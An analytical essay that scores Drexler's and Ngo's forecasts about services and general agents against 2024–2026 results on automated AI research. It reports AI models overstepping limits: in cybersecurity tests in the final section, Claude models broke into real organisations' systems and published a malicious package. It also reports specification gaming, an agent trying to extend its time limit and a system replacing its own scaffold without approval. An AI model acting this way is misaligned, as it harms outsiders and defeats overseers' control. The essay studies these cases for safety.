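METR also ran AIDE with o1-preview on seven AI research tasks, such as making code for graphics processors (GPUs) run faster. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE beat human experts on average within the first six hours, and in one task wrote faster GPU code than any of nine experts managed in 64 hours. People overtook it when they had more time. AIDE tended to keep patching its best program even when the task needed a different approach.

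### Karpathy's overnight loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a system with almost no scaffold. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three main files. The data file prepares the text and measures results, and nobody changes it. The training file contains a small language model and the code that trains it, and the agent may edit any part of this file. The third file contains plain-English instructions for the agent and is the only one the person edits.

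The user starts an ordinary coding agent in the folder and leaves it running. The agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is the number of bits per byte that the trained model would need to encode text it has not seen:

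$$\text{bpb} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $B$ is the length of the text in bytes, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token $x_i$ after reading the ones before it. Better predictions give a lower score. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable when the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

The older search methods are still competitive on this task. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran nine methods three times each, with 24 hours of training time per run. They automatically extracted 14 settings from the training file, such as the network's depth and learning rates, and chose a range for each. The older algorithms could change only these settings, while code-editing agents could change the whole file.

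CMA-ES, one of the older algorithms, draws each new combination of settings $x$ from a bell-shaped distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 C)$$

The vector $\mu$ is its current best guess, $\sigma$ sets how far it strays from that guess, and the matrix $C$ records which settings to change together. CMA-ES updates all three as results come in. Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid in which a language model sees these values on 30% of the trials and may replace the proposed settings with its own. These are some of the results:

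| Method | What it can change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Karpathy's starting code) | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | Whole training file | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | Whole training file | 0.9770 |
| TPE, another older algorithm | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
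| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and TPE effectively tied, because the gap between them was much smaller than the variation between runs. Qwen3.5-27B did worse than random search when it could only choose settings, but much better when it could edit code. Two other Qwen-based methods proposed settings that exhausted memory about as often as random search did, even though at least one could see which earlier attempts had failed.

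The hybrid worked because it combined CMA-ES's record of hundreds of results with the language model's knowledge of how such networks normally behave. In one trial, the language model changed a batch size from 133,143 to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware.

Drexler would have expected a general model and a specialised tool to do better together than apart. But CMA-ES is a fixed algorithm, not a trained specialist, and a coding agent could run it as one of its tools. The language models in this experiment had no tools, and the experiment covered only one small network, so it does not show how a newer agent with a full set of tools would compare.

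People also supplied some of the best ideas in the agent's starting code. Karpathy's training file uses Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights that came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon cut the contest's training time by 21% in October 2024. It counts Muon among the deep contributions, which came from people, and notes that AI helped with four recent improvements.

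### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic reports one test of how well its models carry out experiments and another of how well they choose the next step. In the first test, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

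The possible speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, as Anthropic points out, so the figure of 52 doesn't mean that the company can train its models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. It shows very fast progress at a task where the goal and the scoring method are fixed in advance.

To test judgement, Anthropic took sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone wrong, showed various models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

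Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, these percentages overstate how the models compare with researchers in general. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If $q$ is the share of decisions in which researchers go astray, a model would win roughly

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1 - q)$$

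of all comparisons. This is more than half only if researchers go astray in at least 68% of their decisions. The calculation is crude, since most decisions probably fall somewhere between the two sets, but it suggests that Mythos Preview was better suited to offering a second opinion than to replacing the researcher. The increase from 51% to 64% is still evidence that judgement is improving, though with only 129 moments each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

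### Weak models teaching strong ones

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment gave agents a whole research problem, rather than just the choice of a next step. The agents had to work out how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. This problem matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

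$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

$P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak supervisor's own performance, $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and $P_{\text{method}}$ is the strong model's performance when the weak supervisor trains it using the method under test. A score of 0 means the strong model performs no better than the weak supervisor, and a score of 1 means it performs as well as it does when trained on correct answers.

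Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains that two researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. Using small open models from Alibaba, a 4-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, they recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over the task. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their results. After five more days, the copies had recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

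The agents designed every experiment themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

The comparison with people is less even than it looks, because the agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work about 112. But a company choosing between agents and researchers would also consider cost, and $22 an hour is cheap for research.

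More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, an anonymous summary, reports a statistically insignificant gain of 0.5 points on a production version of Claude Sonnet. The agents had found methods that suited two small models and one measure, and much of the improvement may have been specific to those models and that measure.

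Agents can do better on some safety problems. In a later trial, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted while largely preserving the model's general abilities. These scores also came from public benchmarks.

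### A trial without a fixed score

Agents did much worse on research questions that came with no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the result like a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

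They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented GPUs and full access to the web. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

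The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

However, on a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, found the writing hard to follow, and thought the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

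According to the logs, the agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The agent working on tables tested six approaches, mostly on small or artificial datasets, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

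The agents failed despite criticism from their own AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections that the human graders raised later. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting over with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. David Africa, who graded the other paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

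To find out whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent did better in finding a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it showed most of the same faults. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it could test its best idea properly. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

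The trial covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the results. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who designed the study acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study also required the agents to produce a paper, which may have encouraged papers about negative results. These weaknesses are probably not enough to explain scores of 1 and 2, especially since both papers also broke the conference's page limit.

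### Why the results differ

A better model can't explain why the agents at Anthropic succeeded, because they ran Claude Opus 4.6, and the agents whose papers were rejected ran the newer Opus 4.8. The tasks themselves were different:

| Trial | Who chose the question | How agents could measure progress | Human work for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models teaching strong ones | Anthropic's researchers | Share of the gap recovered | Two people for seven days | 97%, against 23% for people |
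| Speeding up training code | Anthropic | Running time, with fixed correctness checks | Four to eight hours by a skilled person | About 52 times as fast, against 4 times for the person |
| Two unpublished papers | The papers' authors | AI reviews of drafts | Months of work by specialists | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

The most important difference is probably the scoring rule. When Anthropic's agents tried a bad idea, the server returned a low score, and they could move on without understanding why it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they had no score that would reveal a bad choice. They learned from an AI review that the paper was weak, but they lacked the judgement to turn that into a better experiment.

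An agent can raise a fixed score without doing what people wanted. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on reducing the time it takes to train an image classifier. Claude Fable 5 got the best result, but it also gamed the specification. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming in their trial. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them.

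The cost of each experiment matters because it limits how far trial and error can make up for poor judgement. If each experiment has an independent chance $p$ of producing an improvement, the chance that at least one of $n$ experiments does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that a single experiment succeeds, is 1%, the 100 experiments that Karpathy's agent can run overnight have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The last experiment in the personas trial took nine hours on three GPUs. Only 16 experiments of that length could run one after another in six days, which would lower the chance to 15%, so an agent limited to 16 has to choose them well.

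Cost doesn't explain everything, since the agents running Opus 4.8 left most of their model budget unspent. The experiments in Anthropic's trial were cheap because they used small models, but the small models may also be why the results didn't carry over to production.

The researchers' choice of question also affected how hard each trial was. Anthropic's researchers picked a problem with a clear floor and ceiling, which suited automation well, and their human baseline was only a week's work by two people. Kirgis and colleagues picked papers aimed at a top conference, so their agents had to match the results of serious human projects. The agents might have done well on an equally difficult problem that could be scored easily and reliably, but none of these trials tests that.

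In each trial, one general model ran the whole project without a separate specialist for each stage, which fits Ngo's forecast. But the agents were much better at bounded tasks with a clear measure of success, which fits Drexler's expectation that services would do well at such tasks. The agents failed at deciding what to do next when the original plan wasn't working, which is the part of research that is hardest to specify as a service.

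It isn't clear how much this weakness slows AI development. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer (the network design behind current language models) arrive years apart. If that is right, agents could speed up most of the work without good judgement of their own. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier research depends on open-ended questions. Companies have released stronger models since these trials, so the failures of mid-2026 may not last.

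### People set the direction, and agents improve other models

In all these experiments, people chose the problem and either wrote the scoring rule or graded the result. In Karpathy's setup, the person edits only the instructions and the agent edits only the training code. This division of work fits Drexler's claim that people would move from implementation to describing tasks and judging results. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue, and deciding which experiments are worth running has become a larger part of research.

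Google's assessment of its own model is consistent with this. The company has set two thresholds, one for a model's ability to automate machine-learning research and one for its ability to greatly accelerate it. FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

Agents also don't alter their own weights while they work. Karpathy's agent, for example, trains a separate network with about 50 million parameters. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. In such cases, the improvement appears in another model, which the company can test before releasing it. No system modifies itself, as Drexler expected. However, he also expected development systems to be separate from products, and GPT-5.6 Sol is used as both.

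Some systems do rewrite the software around the model. In AIDE², the successor to AIDE, an outer loop changes the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments, tests each new version on separate benchmarks and keeps the ones that score better. A program applies the tests, and nobody has to approve a new version before it replaces the old one. Xu and colleagues report that one run lasted about eight days.

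Rewriting a scaffold also takes judgement, and models have had trouble with it. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the complete logs and asked it to improve the agents' scaffold. The model made broad changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done in their research, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems.

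## How the forecast fared across the six cases

General models do most of the work in all six cases, usually within limits set by people or ordinary software. In 2019, neither Drexler nor Ngo described quite that combination. Drexler mostly wrote about narrower systems, and Ngo expected the limits to give way. Here are the answers to the four questions for each case:

| Case | What developers trained | Where the task-specific part sits | Effect of a simpler scaffold | Who chooses the question and judges the answer |
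|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary program search | A specialist in 2022, general models since | Evaluator, starting program, problem description | Little or no loss on small budgets; untested on large ones | People pose the problem; an evaluator scores results |
| Laboratory science | General models for planning, separate specialists for proteins | Weights of the protein models; tools, prompts, laboratory tests | Removing web search hurt most; no single agent tested on the same budget | People choose the goal in nearly every system; experiments and human experts judge |
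| Mathematics | Specialists in 2024, general models with extra training on proof since 2025 | Some of the training; the formal statement, if there is one | One prompt to one agent was enough for hundreds of results | People choose the problems; Lean or mathematicians check proofs |
| Paper-writing pipelines | Nothing new | Prompts and workflow | Newer models write a draft in one pass; no whole pipeline compared with a single agent | People choose the topic and what to submit; models choose ideas and review drafts |
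| Coding agents | General models with heavy extra training on code | Some of the training; the user's request and the project's tests | Almost no change in success with 2026 models, but large changes in cost | Users set the task; tests, people and other models judge |
| Machine-learning research | General models | Starting code and scoring rule | Simple methods roughly match a tree search | People choose the problem and usually the score |

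### Where the specialisation went

Specialisation in a system's weights is hard to change, but a new prompt, tool, evaluator or workflow can put the same model to a different job. Changes that are easier to make have less effect on what the model can do.

Between 2022 and 2026, models trained for particular tasks became less competitive with general models. General models overtook DeepMind's specialist model for matrix multiplication in three years and its specialist models for Olympiad problems in one. They did not replace the protein models, because text contains so little of what those models learned. Fixed workflows also became less competitive, most clearly in coding, where they had been cheaper and better in 2024.

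Evaluators and tools remained important. One kind of agent did very well at machine-learning research when it had a reliable score and badly when it didn't, and AgenticEvolve lost most of its advantage when it couldn't run experiments. Labour is therefore still divided, but much of the division is between a general model and ordinary software such as a proof checker, a simulator or a set of tests. Few of the specialised parts outside biology are AI systems, though Drexler expected many of them to be.

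### Scoring the six claims

1. Diverse, specialised tools automate research. This was mostly wrong. Mathematics and program search decide it, because in both fields the same company built specialists first and then did better with general models. Laboratory science is a real exception. In the afterword to his report, Drexler singled out automated architecture search as an area where progress had exceeded his expectations. General models can now edit the whole training program, although the older search algorithms still do as well at tuning its settings.

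2. Automation keeps the familiar division of research into visible tasks. This was about half right. Paper-writing pipelines and laboratory systems still read, plan, experiment and analyse in recognisable stages. Coding agents do the equivalent jobs in any order within one session, so a person can find the tasks in a log but not in the design of the system. Mathematics is the strongest evidence against the claim, since readers can inspect a finished proof but see little of how the model found it.

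3. Agents are optional, and general ones find little demand. The claim holds as Drexler worded it, but his reasoning was poor. Coding decides both points, because coding agents aren't AGI agents in his sense, yet programmers pay for broad competence. Drexler also deserves only modest credit for the literal claim, because Ngo too expected services to come first.

4. Systems that develop AI stay separate from their products, and none modifies itself. Machine-learning research decides this one, and the result is mixed. General models don't retrain themselves while they work, but companies sell the same models that help to build their successors. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as a system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says it has not reached that point. AIDE² comes closest to breaking the claim, since it replaces its own scaffold without a person approving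 the change.

5. People move from implementation to describing tasks and judging results. This is Drexler's best prediction, and all six cases support it. One Anthropic employee reported in 2026 that about five months had passed since they last wrote any code themselves. The part about judging is less secure than the part about describing, because models now review papers, rank hypotheses and check code. Anthropic still sees a human advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, but only "for now".

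6. Optimisation sharpens task focus. This was wrong about abilities and remains undecided about behaviour. Drexler wrote that competences far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", and gave the example of theorem-proving in a vision system. Companies now sell single models that read images, translate, write software and prove theorems. Coding is the deciding case, because years of heavy optimisation for one kind of work left the models' other abilities in place. The evidence on behaviour points both ways. AgenticEvolve's agents stopped when they had solved the problem, but The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit.

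The strong and weak readings agree on the claim that proved most accurate, so that claim isn't evidence for one over the other. On each of the other five claims, the weak reading, in which only the roles need to be narrow, is closer to what happened.

### Why general models won as components

Matthew Barnett gave the clearest economic explanation in 2023, when he argued that the services model needed an update. Training a separate model for each task was reasonable when training budgets were tiny, as most were in 2018, but it is very wasteful when each model needs around $10^{25}$ training calculations to perform adequately.

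His example compares two ways of automating an economy. In one, each task costs \$1 trillion to automate separately. In the other, developers spend \$999 billion once on a general model and then \$1 billion to adapt it to each task. For $n$ tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are

$$C_{\text{separate}} = 1000\,n \qquad\qquad C_{\text{general}} = 999 + n$$

The first task costs \$1 trillion by either route. The second costs another \$1 trillion by the separate route, but \$1 billion by the general route. For ten tasks, the separate route costs \$10 trillion in total and the general route costs \$1.009 trillion, about a tenth as much.

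Barnett invented these figures to make the point, but it doesn't depend on them. If $s$ is the cost of automating a task separately, $F$ the cost of the general model and $c$ the cost of adapting it, the general route is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{F}{s - c}$$

Even if the general model cost ten times as much as in his example, it would break even at ten tasks, and an economy has many thousands.

The two routes also differ in timing. With separate models, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and slowly move on to less profitable ones. With a general model, they could automate almost nothing until the model existed, and then a great deal soon afterwards. Barnett therefore expected progress to come in a large jump, although he acknowledged that generality increases gradually.

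Sharing costs across tasks helps explain why optimisation didn't strip out broad knowledge. But cost can't be the whole reason general models won, since AlphaEvolve and the 2025 Olympiad models also got better results than the specialists they followed. Ngo's argument about shared faculties helps account for those results, because much of what a model learns about reasoning or programming in one subject is useful in others. Researchers could also improve a coding agent or a paper-writing pipeline by swapping in a newer general model, while anyone who had built a specialist had to improve it themselves.

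### Pressures the other way

Barnett expected some specialisation to persist because small specialised models are cheaper to run. If a specialist costs $D$ to make and saves $r$ per use, it pays for itself after $D/r$ uses. In Barnett's example, training a specialist from scratch costs \$999 billion more than adapting the general model, which would take about 100 trillion uses to recover at a saving of one cent per use. If a company could instead shrink an adapted general model into a small one for \$10 million, it would recover the cost after a billion uses, which is plausible for something like translation. Barnett thought a chief executive's job might need so much breadth that nobody would want to narrow the model.

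On this account, specialized models come after general models and are derived from them. The six cases show only a little of this. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used fast, cheap models for most of their samples, and some coding agents pass work to smaller models, but most of these are general models, not narrow ones. Research may be a poor place to look for the effect, because a discovery is worth much more than the computing it takes, and few research tasks are repeated a billion times.

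A different pressure comes from training. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies have converged on targeting coding and AI research. He attributes much of the progress to reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result. Mechanize, which makes these environments, says each one takes one engineer a week and addresses a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed also quotes Zhengdong Wang, who says larger models used to bring many new abilities at once, but "now we put in the work to unlock each one".

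Reed thinks models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the necessary data doesn't exist. The internet is full of writing about negotiation or management, but it describes the work without recording how to do it. He compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the exception because programmers produce text, so the data includes the work itself.

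If he is right, the cost of adapting a general model to a new task, $c$, is much higher than Barnett supposed. Suppose the general model costs \$500 billion and each adaptation costs another \$500 billion. Ten tasks would then cost \$5.5 trillion, still less than the \$10 trillion for separate models, but the saving would be much smaller and automation would arrive one task at a time. That would look more like the gradual process Drexler described. Unlike in Drexler's account, though, each new skill would go into the same weights as the old ones, so the process would still produce a general model.

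Reed admits that parts of his argument are guesses, and he claims that skills learned this way transfer poorly largely because he hasn't seen convincing evidence that they transfer well. OpenAI's mathematics results in October are some evidence against him, since one model made progress in many branches of mathematics, mostly from single prompts. But in mathematics, as in coding, the written text is the work and a program can often check it, so the results provide little evidence about jobs where neither is true.

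Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that developers should choose specialisation deliberately. They question whether even humans are truly general and call AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. This is a recommendation for the field, so it isn't evidence that the forecast was accurate.

### Drexler's own verdict

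In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He conceded that he "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", and that language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought the abstract model fitted the facts quite well. Developers were using one general technology for translation, programming and medical questions, and they specialized it for each job with further training and prompts. He summed this up as "Generality facilitates specialization", which is almost the opposite of his 2019 view that generality was "a challenge, not a default".

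Drexler made two other concessions in 2023 that matter more for the argument. He said that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and that language models showed how one system could contain broad abilities. The second point "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his case that an AGI agent would be more complex than a set of services, which had been one of the main reasons for expecting services. His remaining claim was about value, since he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more useful or safer.

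His later essays are more confident. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, describes general models directing specialised agents and argues that being a generalist is itself becoming "a specialized role". This fairly describes how a coding agent hands work to sub-agents, but those sub-agents are often copies of the model that directs them. Counting a generalist as a specialist also makes it hard to identify any system that isn't one.

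In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler writes that systems with multiple components "have become dominant" and that developments fit the direction his framework anticipated. The only outside evidence he cites for this is a Berkeley AI Research post from February 2024. Nearly every system in the six cases combines a model with tools or an evaluator, so his description is accurate. But his account of the trend is out of date, because early 2024 was close to the high point for elaborate scaffolds and much of the evidence since then has favoured simpler ones.

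The same essay describes the work as "not an exercise in prediction". Drexler presents it as an analysis of what would have to be true for AI to go well, which is worthwhile but makes it awkward to claim credit for anticipating events.

### Many services or a few models

Barnett's 2023 article also started an argument about what Drexler had got right. Barnett credited him with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that this was only trivially true, because everyone had expected AI systems to be copied. He thought it mattered more that all the copies of GPT-4 were the same model, with the same memories and mostly the same values, and that an upgrade reached all of them together. Drexler had described a modular world of tools that people could combine like products in an economy, but Kokotajlo saw three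 big laboratories with three big models. He thought this was already closer to a single agent than a reader of the 2019 report would have expected, and was moving further in that direction.

Barnett agreed that the identical copies and the lack of modularity counted against Drexler, but he denied that GPT-4 was a unified entity, since its copies did not plot or coordinate with one another to achieve long-term goals. He saw it as a bounded service whose values depended partly on the prompt. He added that a general model could still support a modular economy, just as human assistants have general abilities without making all labour the same. Kokotajlo thought Barnett had retreated to a narrower meaning of "unified entity".

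Drexler and Kokotajlo were partly arguing about two different properties, sameness and common purpose. The six cases support Kokotajlo on sameness. When developers wanted a team, they usually gave one model several sets of instructions, and the Virtual Lab's agents agreed with each other too readily. Drexler had expected diverse, independent systems to check one another's work, and copies of one model are a weak substitute, partly because they share its faults. Kokotajlo also said that the outcome would look somewhat like Drexler's world if different companies owned millions of differently trained versions of the largest models, but none of the six cases fits that description.

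So far, these cases support Barnett's view on common purpose more than Kokotajlo's. Copies of a model now work together, as Anthropic's nine agents did when they shared results on a forum, but the goal came from the people who set the task. Two copies of the same model can also work for rival companies at the same time. However, Kokotajlo was mainly concerned about future systems that would learn continually and keep their goals in their weights, and success at bounded research tasks can't settle what those systems would do.

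Concentration in a few companies is weaker evidence against Drexler's forecast than it may seem, because the forecast was about how AI systems are organised and did not require many companies. One participant in the discussion recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

### Could anything have refuted the weak reading?

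Another participant warned against judging a forecaster by a list of hits and misses, and suggested comparing forecasts with rival forecasts. Barnett agreed, and added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score. The weak reading is also too unclear to score.

Drexler's model of automated research is too flexible for any discovery about architecture to refute. He calls it "fully generic", meaning that it assumes nothing about what the technology contains or about the pace and order in which tasks become automated. He says it is safe to assert that complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which rules out very little. He also writes that a broad, integrated set of services is general AI, and that it differs from the usual picture chiefly in terminology, in concreteness and in not assuming a unitary agent.

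The weak reading does have content in what it implies about limits and control. Several observations would count against it:

- A system that keeps changing its own weights as it works, with no stage of testing in between, does better than fixed releases, and companies switch to it.
- An agent with an open-ended goal does better research than the same model given a series of bounded tasks.
- Agents that exchange information in a form people can't read do better than agents that exchange text and code, and developers accept the loss of oversight.
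- Research improves when people stop choosing the questions.

None of these has clearly happened in the six cases, but that gives the forecast only limited support, because nobody has tested an open-ended goal against bounded tasks with the same model and budget. The closest evidence is the trial with two unpublished papers, where agents failed when they had to decide what would answer the question. That supports the weak reading, though it may only reflect the weaknesses of mid-2026 models. Anthropic's rising success rate on vaguely specified engineering tasks is evidence against that reading, since staff now gain by leaving more of the problem undefined.

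Events between 2023 and 2026 could have refuted the weak reading but were unlikely to, so it has passed only a few mild tests. The strong reading was a riskier prediction, and it turned out to be wrong.

### Ngo's forecast by the same standard

Ngo made riskier claims about components, and most of them turned out to be right. The mathematics and coding cases support his doubts about modules whose roles people specify. He described systems learning new tasks quickly, and prompting a general model is close to that. He was also right that an overseer would need broad understanding, because in every case that has a coordinator, the coordinator is a general model.

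Some evidence went against Ngo. Protein models, proof checkers and human-written evaluators are all parts with roles that people specified, and removing them would make the systems worse or their results harder to trust. He was also less accurate about how general systems would arise. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he noted that many researchers expected to build them by training agents through reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, and he used this to argue that the results would not be bounded. General models instead learned first from huge amounts of text, without acting in any world. Reinforcement learning became important later, mostly on tasks such as fixing bugs and proving theorems. Reed's account of purpose-built environments suggests that the approach Ngo described may still matter, but it isn't how these models gained their broad abilities.

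Ngo's most important inference was that a system able to learn new tasks so quickly would no longer be a service. That has not held so far. By 2026, general models could pick up many new tasks from a page of instructions, but people still mostly used them for jobs with a beginning and an end. Broad ability has proved easier to separate from open-ended goals than he suggested.

His forecast is also hard to refute, because it is mainly about the first strongly superhuman AGI, and a defender can treat every bounded system as an early step towards it. A fairer test is whether change is going in the direction he predicted, and the answer differs between his claims. Hand-designed structure has clearly become less useful as models have improved. People have begun handing decisions to AI, starting with small ones, such as which experiment to run next or whether a code change is safe to merge. No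 case shows a company letting AI decide its overall goals.

Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research comes closest to testing Ngo's argument that efficiency will push people out of decisions. Its models improved on researchers' strong choices only about a fifth of the time, so it still made sense to leave such choices to people. If that share passed a half, keeping researchers in charge of the next step would start to slow a company's research, and this would be the first hard test of Drexler's expectation that people will keep setting the direction.

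## What the record implies for safety

Drexler's forecast also supports an argument about safety, which has three steps:

1. Bounded services can automate research, including research on AI itself.
2. Such services do not need a general agent at their core.
3. People can therefore automate research without the risk of inner misalignment in such a core.

The six cases support the first step for research tasks with a clear measure of success. They bear most directly on the second, because developers put a general model at the centre of nearly every system. But the developers' choice doesn't prove that narrow services could not have done the work. Specialist systems such as AlphaTensor and AlphaProof did useful work before general models overtook them, and nobody has tried to automate a whole field of research with narrow models on the budget of a leading general one. The second step may therefore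 still be true as a statement about what research requires, but it has become much harder to use as a safety plan, since companies would have to give up better or cheaper tools.

The third step also has a weakness, because narrow systems can learn the wrong goal too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. This is inner misalignment, but it is harmless because the agent can only play one game. Narrow services are therefore safe mostly because their abilities are limited. A general model with an equally small error in its goal could do more harm, because it can also write software and use a network.

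Drexler titled one section of his report "The AI-services model brings ample risks", but he gave several reasons why services should still be easier to control than a general agent. Newer evidence bears on three of them: that optimisation keeps systems focused on their tasks, that reinforcement learning doesn't produce systems that seek reward, and that diverse systems can check one another.

### Focus without restraint

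The best evidence on whether optimisation keeps a general model's behaviour focused comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target computer in a fictional scenario. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left the connection open.

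No model dropped the exercise to pursue something else, though the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment.

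It did find recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

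Drexler made his claim conditional on charging for unintended effects. Suppose the earlier trade-off between error $E$ and cost $C$, weighted by $\lambda$, also includes harm to outsiders, $H$, with its own weight $\mu$, so that a system learns to minimise

$$E + \lambda C + \mu H$$

It will take a harmful step whenever

$$\Delta E > \lambda\,\Delta C + \mu\,\Delta H$$

where $\Delta E$ is the reduction in error. If $\mu$ is close to zero, a stronger focus on the task makes the system more dangerous to everyone else. The incidents are therefore compatible with what Drexler wrote, but they show that a clearly stated goal isn't enough to meet his condition.

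A defender of bounded services could also point out that nobody had bounded these tasks properly, since none of the prompts stated which systems the models could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company. When Anthropic reran the model with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents, including a task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most prone to act against systems outside its scope, and it took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of the capture-the-flag version. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30% of runs. The newer models did so only after generating text that correctly described their surroundings as simulated, so their rate in real systems might be lower.

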